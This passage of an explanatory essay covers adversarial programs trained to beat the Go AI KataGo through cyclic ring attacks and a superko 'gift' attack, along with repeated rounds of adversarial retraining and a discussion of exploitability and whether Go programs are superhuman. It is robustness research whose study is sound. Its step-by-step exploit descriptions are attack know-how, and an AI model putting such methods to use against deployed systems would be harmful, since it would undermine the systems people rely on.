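The last column uses Tseng and colleagues' estimates of computation. Their estimate for KataGo's training is higher than Wang and colleagues', so the original adversary's share is 10% here instead of 14%.

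The retrained networks are harder to beat than the 2022 network was, especially with deep search. But the table doesn't show that another year of such training made KataGo steadily safer, since the adversaries' win rate at 4,096 visits rose from each network to the next. Part of this rise may be due to luck in what each adversary found.

New attacks did not require more computation either. Wang and colleagues had thought it plausible that much more training on positions with circular groups would make the computation needed to exploit KataGo prohibitive. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network started from the one that had beaten the May 2023 network and needed about 290 more GPU-days of training, less than 1% of the computation used to train the network it beat.

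### How the new rings differ

The newer adversaries used different shapes. Against the December 2023 network, the adversary built an inner group with a distinctive pattern of two crosswise cuts. Against the May 2024 network, it led KataGo to form a larger, oblong ring. In one game described in *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, KataGo closed such a ring at move 198 with 65,536 visits. That move lost the game, although the adversary did not capture the ring until move 233.

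Pelrine learned both attacks and used them against the December 2023 network. The one with the crosswise cuts took more than 20 attempts before Pelrine won, with KataGo using 512 visits. In the failed games, KataGo usually responded to the danger in time. Pelrine succeeded by combining the last threat to the ring with a threat to capture some stones attached to it. KataGo correctly avoided a move that would have saved those stones but lost the ring. After Pelrine captured them, however, it played elsewhere and missed its last chance to save the rest.

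The larger ring was easier, and Pelrine won on the third attempt, with KataGo using 4,096 visits. At move 142 KataGo made an eye for the ring, which was odd because there were still points to take elsewhere and the ring had several ways to escape. It may have partly detected the danger. But at move 232 it missed an attack on one of the surrounding groups that would have led to a seki and saved the ring.

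Wu thinks it matters little which kind of ring a particular adversary finds. Rings can be large or small, with a big eye, a small eye or none, and the group inside can be alive, dead or unsettled. The number of liberties varies for every group involved, and there may be kos as well, so the number of combinations is enormous. Ordinary capturing races are just as varied, but self-play includes so many of them that the network learns to judge them reasonably well. This learning apparently doesn't carry over to rings. An adversary needs only one combination that KataGo misjudges, and it has no reason to look for others once it is winning.

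The same method more easily corrected errors in the flying dagger, an opening played in one corner, presumably because its many variations all start from the same few stones.

### The gift attack

One of the adversaries trained against the December 2023 network learned to make KataGo give up two stones for nothing, without using rings. Tseng and colleagues had started it from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, hoping it would find something else. It won 91% of its games at 512 visits, after training with about 6% of KataGo's computation.

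The attack depends on positional superko, the rule against recreating any earlier board. In this made-up corner, KataGo is White (O) and it is White's turn:

```
     A B C D
  5  O O O O
  4  X X X O
  3  . X X O
  2  X X O O
  1  . O . O
```

Black's group has one eye, at A3, and is dead. If Black plays at A1, the group has only one liberty left and White captures all of it by playing at A3. White therefore doesn't need to do anything here. The attack works if White plays at A1 anyway:

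1. White plays A1, which makes a group of two stones with one liberty, at C1.
2. Black plays C1 and captures both stones.
3. White would now like to play B1 and capture the stone at C1. This would restore the board from before White's first move, so positional superko forbids it.
4. White has to play elsewhere. If Black can ignore that move, Black plays B1 and has two eyes, at A1 and A3. The dead group is alive.

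White can avoid the loss by making a threat that Black has to answer. That exchange changes the rest of the board, so White may then capture at B1. The adversary therefore tries to leave KataGo without such threats. Under situational superko, which also takes into account whose turn it is, White could recapture immediately but would gain nothing, because the corner would be back where it started.

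*Positional adversarial training* follows a game in which KataGo already estimated its winning chance at 98% at move 24. KataGo first offered two stones at move 206, when doing so was still harmless. After the adversary made an eye at move 263, the same kind of offer would bring a large dead group back to life, and KataGo made it at move 344. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but it made the same mistake on the other side of the board at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

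KataGo trained with superko, and its input marks the moves that superko forbids. But that mark appears only after the adversary has captured the two stones, when the mistake has already happened. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions don't change with the type of superko. Wu's best guess is that similar shapes are common in ordinary games, where the moves come in a different order and the recapture is legal. The network would then learn that the shape is harmless and miss the rare case where superko forbids the recapture.

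The gift attack works less well against deep search than the cyclic attack does, because the damage is only two or three moves away. Pelrine reproduced it against KataGo without search, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. In those games KataGo reached the positions the attack needs but did not offer the stones. The passing attack also works less well against deep search.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

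KataGo's developers had to keep the number of special training games small because their main aim is a program that plays well. Tseng and colleagues tried a more thorough repair by alternately training a defender and an attacker, starting with the KataGo network of June 2022 and the original cyclic adversary.

In each of nine rounds, the defender played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. When the defender's results stopped improving, the researchers trained the adversary against the new defender until the adversary won most of its games or reached a limit on computation.

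With 256 visits, each defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained against, and it also beat the earlier ones. The defenders rarely reached 100%, even though these adversaries played very badly by normal standards, and defenders that hardly searched remained vulnerable.

The ninth defender was still exploitable, losing 59% of its games against the ninth adversary at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training that adversary took 26% as much computation as the defender's training, which includes all the earlier rounds. All nine adversaries captured rings and differed mainly in the group they built inside the ring. The ninth preferred a very small group. For a human player, these differences are slight and don't make the attack much harder to stop.

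The training also made the defender weaker at ordinary Go. The 2022 network it started from won 66% of their games when both used 4,096 visits, a difference of about 115 Elo points. This loss is much larger than the 30 points lost with the pass-alive defence, and the trained defender was only partly secure.

The researchers also tested the defender against an attacker that had not taken part in the nine rounds. They took an early, non-cyclic version of the original adversary and trained it directly against the ninth defender. It learned its own cyclic attack, with a long ring and many stones in atari. After training with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender, it won 81% of its games against the defender at 512 visits.

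At 4,096 visits, however, it won only 4%, and more training did not help. A second new adversary, trained from the final version of the original, won 91% at 512 visits but also failed against deeper search. The original adversary had generalised quickly to deep search when it attacked the 2022 network. The nine rounds therefore protected the program against attacks trained with little compute when it searches deeply, though an adversary trained with more compute could still win about half its games.

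The first of these new adversaries ended up using rings, even though its starting version did not and the defender had spent nine rounds learning to stop them. This suggests that the defender had not learned a general way to judge rings. If it had, another weakness should have been easier to find.

Tseng and colleagues see two ways to improve on this. One is to reduce the computation needed to find attacks, which was 18 times that needed to train the defenders. This would allow many more rounds. The other is a training method that lets the network learn about rings in general from a few kinds of ring. They also suggest letting a program keep learning while it is in use, so that an adversary can't practise against a fixed opponent.

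### KataGo's networks in late 2026

KataGo has added support for transformers since these tests. According to its release notes, version 1.16.5 introduced experimental support for training them, but the playing program could not yet run them. Version 1.17.0, released on 29 July 2026, was the first official version that could.

According to KataGo's training site, its new transformer networks are stronger and more efficient than all its earlier ones. The developers uploaded the first transformer to the main training run on 25 August and began switching self-play to the new networks. In September, they wrote that training problems were probably still holding the transformers back. By mid-November, the strongest network with a reliable rating was a transformer, kata1-tf3-b11c768, and volunteers had contributed more than 106 million training games in total.

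There seems to be no published test of how these networks handle cyclic positions, against either the old adversaries or a new one. The latest KataGo network with published results against a retrained cyclic adversary is the one from May 2024. The site's ratings don't test this, because they come from games between KataGo networks, which seldom build the kind of ring that the adversaries aim for. Shin Jin-seo's match didn't test it either, since it ended a week before the first official release with transformer support, and Shin won by playing normal Go.

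Tseng and colleagues' transformer failed badly, so switching to a transformer is unlikely to fix the problem by itself. But that program was small and had no special training on rings. KataGo's transformers have far more games to learn from, including games that started from cyclic positions, and ResTNet's results suggest that transformer layers reduce the number of failures. A test might therefore find that KataGo has become much harder to exploit.

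A useful test would be to train a new adversary against one of the transformers and measure its win rate at several thousand visits or more. Running the old adversaries against the new networks would reveal little, because every retrained network so far has beaten the adversaries it trained against. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network would be an obvious starting point for training. If training a winning adversary again took only a few hundred GPU-days, the switch to transformers would have made little difference.

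## When a certified win counts as a discovery

AlphaGo Zero won all 100 of its games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. The cyclic adversary won 973 of 1,000 games against KataGo playing at 4,096 visits per move. Players study AlphaGo Zero's moves as discoveries but treat the adversary's games mainly as a curiosity. Since the win records are similar and the rules of Go are equally exact in both cases, the explanation for this difference has to include how each program would do against other opponents.

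### One opponent and the best opponent

A strategy is a complete way of playing, such as KataGo with a particular network and number of visits. Let W(σ, τ) be the share of games that strategy σ wins against strategy τ when they alternate colours and komi prevents ties. A match between two strategies estimates this one number.

The best reply to σ is the opponent against which σ does worst. As with KataGo earlier, the exploitability of σ is the best reply's win rate minus one half, so it ranges from 0 for a perfect strategy to 0.5 for one that some opponent beats every time. A match can prove that σ does badly against a particular opponent, but no number of matches can rule out an untested opponent that would do better against it.

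Exploitability is a coarse measure in Go. A strategy reaches the maximum if some opponent, playing either colour, can lead it into one losing mistake in every game. The adversary is probably close to the maximum, since novices beat it. The best humans probably are too, since KataGo would win nearly every even game against them. KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.473. These players differ much more in what it takes to beat them than in exploitability.

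*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Leduc poker, a toy version of the card game. A player that always folds has an exploitability of 1, while one that roughly approximates perfect play has an exploitability of 1.01. A learning program took much longer to learn to exploit the second player, although the two are almost equally exploitable.

Tseng and colleagues therefore use three other standards for Go programs. A program should not make losing blunders that a human would avoid. Training an adversary that beats it should take a lot of computation. And the program should be able to overcome its weaknesses efficiently by searching more.

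### Three players that no rating can rank

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. This table shows how often the player in each row beats the player in each column. The figure for the adversary against KataGo comes from the 1,000 games, and the results against the amateur are rounded to 0% or 100%:

| | Adversary | KataGo | Amateur | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
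| Adversary | – | 97.3% | 0% | 48.7% |
| KataGo | 2.7% | – | 100% | 51.4% |
| Amateur | 100% | 0% | – | 50% |

This cycle makes the results non-transitive, so one rating per player can't represent them. If all three pairs play the same number of games, the best-fitting Elo ratings lie within about 13 points of each other. These ratings predict a win rate close to 50% in every pairing, which is badly wrong for all three.

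Rating a player on only some of its games gives absurd results. A win rate of 97.3% corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo points. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 512 visits has a rating of about 4,500, over 600 points above the top human of the time. The adversary would be rated above 5,100 based on its results against KataGo, but only 17 kyu based on its games against people.

An average win rate also depends on who the opponents are. If one opponent in ten were the adversary and the rest were amateurs, KataGo would win about 90% of its games. A professional would presumably beat both kinds of opponent almost every time and so have a better record, even though KataGo would beat the professional.

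### From an exact score to good play

The argument that a winning program must be playing well has three premises:

1. The score contains no errors.
2. A player that maximises the score does well at what the score measures.
3. The score measures good Go.

If all three were true, the adversary would be an excellent Go player.

The first premise is true of the written rules. The passing attack exploited a difference between those rules and what people mean by winning. Scoring games as people do might deal with that attack, but it wouldn't save the argument, because human players would agree with the score in the cyclic attack.

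The second premise is also sound, as long as it is clear which opponents the player trained against. Training pushes a program towards a high value of

$$J(\sigma) = \sum_\tau p(\tau)\,W(\sigma,\tau)$$

where p(τ) is the share of training games against opponent τ. For AlphaGo Zero, the opponents were recent versions of itself. For the adversary, they were frozen copies of KataGo, and it became very good at beating them.

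The third premise is false. A score measures how well a player did against the actual opponent, whereas good Go normally means moves that also work against the strongest replies. The two measures are sure to agree only when the opponent is perfect, because beating a perfect opponent requires starting from a winning position and making no losing mistake afterwards. KataGo's endgame wins against an exact solver prove that it did this. Wins against Lee or KataGo don't prove the same of the winner, because neither was a perfect opponent.

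Beating the strongest available opponent is usually a sign of good play, because results among ordinary players are mostly transitive. The adversary's win over KataGo, then the strongest public program, is an exception.

### The estimate inside the losing program

The adversary won because KataGo misjudged positions, even though the final score involved no judgment. The final board depends on both players' moves, and KataGo chose its moves using learned estimates. In simplified form, it plays the move m with the highest estimate

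$$\hat V(s \cdot m) = V(s \cdot m) + \varepsilon(s \cdot m)$$

where V is 1 if KataGo would win under perfect play from the new position and 0 if it would lose, and ε is the error in the estimate. If KataGo's ring is already lost but its network gives it a 99% chance of winning, the error is 0.99.

The adversary can't change how the rules count the board, but it can steer the game towards positions where the error ε is large. When KataGo loses because of this error, the game is correctly labelled a win for the adversary, which learns to repeat what worked. Exact scoring therefore helps the adversary's training, because an unreliable score would sometimes reward failed traps.

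Lee also relied on fallible judgment, so AlphaGo's wins could have come from his errors in the same way. But the two programs looked for different kinds of move. If r is the opponent's reply and all estimates are from the program's own side, their searches approximately rated a move m as follows:

$$\text{AlphaGo: } \min_r \hat V(s \cdot m \cdot r) \qquad\qquad \text{adversary: } \sum_r p_K(r)\,\hat V(s \cdot m \cdot r)$$

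Here p_K(r) is the probability that KataGo's policy network gives to reply r. AlphaGo's search concentrated on the replies that looked best for Lee, so a move kept a high rating only if those replies seemed to fail. The adversary's search gave almost no weight to refutations that KataGo was unlikely to play.

A move that AlphaGo chose had therefore already passed a test that many of the adversary's moves would fail. The test isn't conclusive, because AlphaGo also used learned estimates and could have misjudged or overlooked the best reply.

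### Trick plays

Human players have long used moves that work only against weak opponents. A trick play sets a trap that gains a lot if the opponent answers wrongly and loses something if the answer is right. Suppose one gains 20 points against a wrong answer and loses 5 against the right one. If the opponent goes wrong with probability q, the average gain is

$$20q - 5(1-q) = 25q - 5$$

Against a beginner who answers wrongly 60% of the time, the move gains 10 points on average. Against a professional who answers wrongly 2% of the time, it loses 4.5. The move is worth playing whenever q, the chance of a wrong answer, is above 20%, but Go books call it a bad move because they assume the opponent will answer correctly.

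The adversary's strategy is a whole-board trick play. It works because KataGo's q is very high in these positions, and a fixed copy of KataGo doesn't learn from losing. A person would probably start watching for rings after a few such games.

Judging every move by the best reply is too strict for a player who is already losing. Under perfect play, all of that player's moves lose, so the only way to win is to give the opponent chances to make mistakes. A strong player giving a large handicap is in this situation from the first move. A trick play can be the right choice there, but its success shows that the opponent answered badly, not that the position was good.

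### Move 37 and its single opponent

AlphaGo played move 37 against one opponent in one game, so that win alone is weaker statistical evidence than the adversary's 973 wins. If we judged discoveries by the number of certified wins, the adversary would have a stronger claim to one than AlphaGo.

The case for move 37 depends on how other players fared from Lee's side of the board. KataGo finds no reply that refutes the move, and its evaluation hardly changes around it. By contrast, a novice beat the adversary without special preparation.

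The cyclic attack weakens one part of this case. Wu tested three independent copies of AlphaZero (Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo) on positions with rings. According to Wu's comments under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, all three misjudged the positions as badly as KataGo did. Anyone relying on agreement between these programs would have wrongly concluded that KataGo's ring was safe.

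Agreement between programs is still good evidence for move 37, because that move depends on judging quiet positions, which the programs do well. It would be much weaker evidence for a new move that led to a large ring of stones.

### A discovery about KataGo

By any normal standard, the adversary discovered something new. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals and amateurs used it, but Wang and colleagues know of no earlier case of anyone exploiting the weakness. People can also describe the strategy in ordinary Go terms, learn it and use it against programs the adversary never trained on.

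One commenter in the same discussion objected that the attack showed a problem with one program rather than "a fact about Go itself", but withdrew the objection when one of the researchers pointed to the wins against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. The adversary won 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo, and the researcher added that a player who won that share against the top-ranked human would be rated among the world's top 250. Two closed Chinese programs, Golaxy and FineArt, also appeared to misjudge cyclic positions in a video by another player.

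The reply shows that the discovery applies to a whole family of programs, but it is still a discovery about where programs trained in this way go wrong, not about Go. Human experts already knew how to judge the capturing races involved, and the attack didn't change the accepted assessment of any of them.

A won game is direct evidence about the two players. The adversary's win is therefore enough to support the claim that KataGo has a weakness. To claim that move 37 is good, we also have to infer something about the position from the result between the players.

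### What theory promises about self-play

One of the idealised forms of self-play that provably converge to unexploitable play is fictitious play. Each new strategy is the best reply to a mixture of all the earlier ones:

$$\sigma_{t+1} \in \arg\max_\sigma \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} W(\sigma,\sigma_k)$$

In rock-paper-scissors, a player that learns only to beat its latest version will cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back forever. If it instead learns to beat the mixture of all its past versions, the average of its strategies approaches one third for each choice, which no opponent can exploit.

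The proof doesn't cover KataGo, whose training never computes a best reply. In the LessWrong discussion, one of the researchers behind the attack said that some specialists in multi-agent systems regard simple self-play's failure to produce unexploitable strategies as textbook material.

Another commenter there described how training might repeat without progress even with an adversary included. A network that can't recognise rings in general might learn to guard against them in the top left corner. The adversary would then build them in the top right, the network would learn to guard against those and forget the first corner, and so on.

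The nine rounds of attack and defence by Tseng and colleagues don't show this kind of forgetting, probably because each defender's training data still contained games from every earlier round.

Other training methods might do better. Wang and colleagues mention counterfactual regret minimisation, which has beaten professional poker players, and a related approach that works for the board game Stratego. Both aim for strategies that are hard to exploit, but the first is hard to apply to games with very many positions, such as Go.

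### Do cycles disappear among strong players?

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason to expect few cycles among strong programs. It compares the strategies in a game to a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the number of strategies at that level that beat one another in cycles. The top is widest at a fairly low skill level and narrows towards the best play.

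"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In the proof, the players split the board into halves of 180 points and leave the last point of the middle line empty. Each player fills their half in an order that encodes a message of about 1,000 bits identifying their strategy. Both players then look up the winner for that pair of strategies in a prearranged table, and the loser resigns. Since the table can contain any pattern of results, it can contain a cycle of this length.

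These strategies are absurd, and the proof doesn't cover players who are trying to win. The claim that cycles shrink with skill is a hypothesis, which Czarnecki and colleagues tested on small games and samples of players. For Go they used a 3×3 board, with players based on two conventional search methods. The result fitted the hypothesis, but the cyclic adversary won only on boards of 12×12 or larger, so this test couldn't have revealed the kind of weakness it exploits.

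In the simplest version of their model, strategies form layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. If L is the number of the layer, counting down from the top, the three results in the table above require

$$L_{\text{adversary}} \le L_{\text{KataGo}} \le L_{\text{amateur}} \le L_{\text{adversary}}$$

The three must therefore share a layer, so a model meant to separate levels of skill would rank KataGo equal to a human novice. Czarnecki and colleagues regard strict layers as a simplification. A looser version requires only that a stronger group of strategies do at least as well overall as a weaker group, so a member of the weaker group can still beat a member of the stronger one.

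Wang and colleagues present their adversary as evidence against the expectation that strong programs are mostly transitive. That expectation could still hold very close to perfect play, since nobody can beat a perfect strategy more than half the time, but a program can evidently be far stronger than any human without being close enough.

The theory also gives a reason why KataGo might be vulnerable. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that training against a sufficiently varied population guarantees progress, whereas training against a single opponent can get stuck in a cycle. The cyclic adversary fits their warning that a learning program told to beat certain opponents may find a weak strategy that happens to do so.

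### A learned best reply to AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind and the University of Alberta attacked a copy of AlphaZero at about the same time as Wang's team attacked KataGo. They kept AlphaZero fixed and trained another program to beat it. Against a fixed opponent, Go becomes a single-learner problem, and the optimal solution is the strategy that does best against that opponent. As in Wang and colleagues' method, the learner's search used the opponent's policy network to predict the opponent's moves.

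The first tests of the method used games small enough that the best reply could be computed exactly. Against players that moved at random, the learner usually achieved at least 95% of the best possible result.

The first Go experiments compared two versions of AlphaZero, each using 800 visits per move. The first version's value network learned from final game results, while the second's learned partly from its own estimates 25 moves later. The second version won about 77% of the games between them, but the learner beat it in roughly 40% of games, compared with 20% against the first.

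This suggests that choosing the program that wins a direct match can mean choosing the more exploitable one. There is only weak evidence that training on exact results makes a program harder to exploit. Win rates of 20% and 40% are both below one half, so they don't prove that either version is exploitable. The difference between them might also reflect how well each training run happened to go.

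Training in stages, starting with an AlphaZero that hardly searched, worked much better. Wang and colleagues report win rates of 90% without search and 65% at 800 visits, which imply exploitabilities of at least 0.40 and 0.15. The same method had looked much less effective before the researchers changed the training schedule, which shows how misleading a failed attack can be.

This AlphaZero's strength is uncertain because it never played humans or KataGo. Wang and colleagues estimated its rating through chains of other programs. The chain starting from GNU Go, an old program, gave 3,174, about the level of the world's top 300. The chain starting from Pachi gave 3,419 or 3,813, depending on how strong they assumed Pachi was. The top human was rated 3,845 at the time. A third chain, through earlier versions of AlphaGo, put it slightly above Lee.

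Timbers and colleagues report how often their learner won, but don't describe its winning strategy. It might have played good Go, found a trap like the cyclic attack, or combined the two. Games against amateurs would help tell these apart, because a strong player would win them and a program like the cyclic adversary would lose.

### Is KataGo superhuman?

KataGo beats the best humans on even terms but loses to a strong amateur who knows the cyclic attack. Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* took the attack as a sign that such superiority can be fragile. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* went further, arguing that Go programs are probably not superhuman at all.

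The case against the word is that people have beaten these programs under the normal rules, on even terms and without computer help during the game. Pelrine even won after giving the program a nine-stone handicap. The post's author compares the attack to preparing for a match against the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. If a friend or a computer found a flaw in one of Carlsen's openings, the player who used it would still get credit for the win, because players win by knowing things their opponents don't, wherever that knowledge came from.

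A critic replied that the comparison fails if the preparation is extreme enough. If someone could query a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times and train a program on the answers, it would be doubtful whether that person had really beaten him. No human champion has faced such an attack, so it may be unfair to hold KataGo to this standard.

The author answered that people can't memorise millions of positions, so they have to learn a general idea and apply it themselves, as they would with a human trainer's advice. The author also expected that only another top grandmaster could exploit any flaws in Carlsen's play, whereas KataGo makes mistakes that a weak player would avoid. This second point seems stronger because it concerns the size of the error, not how anyone found it.

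One argument for calling KataGo superhuman is its results against people who play normally. The American Go teacher Nate Morse, whom Lantz interviewed in *go lives* about Shin Jin-seo's match, calls the program "100% superhuman". Shin received a two-stone handicap and still lost a game. The word "superhuman" would also be useless if it required a program to have no exploitable weakness, since only a perfect player could meet that standard, and people have never judged human champions by it.

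The Center for Human-Compatible AI, in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes*, takes the middle position that a system can surpass top professionals in typical situations and do worse than an amateur in others. This view fits the evidence best. KataGo is superhuman in the sense that it is stronger than any human in ordinary play, but some humans can beat the 2022 network, and its judgment is not better than a human's in every position.

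Only the first meaning matters for most new openings, because players want to know how a move performs in the kinds of games that usually follow it. But in a position with a large unsettled ring, a careful amateur's count of the liberties may be more reliable than the 2022 network's 99% estimate.
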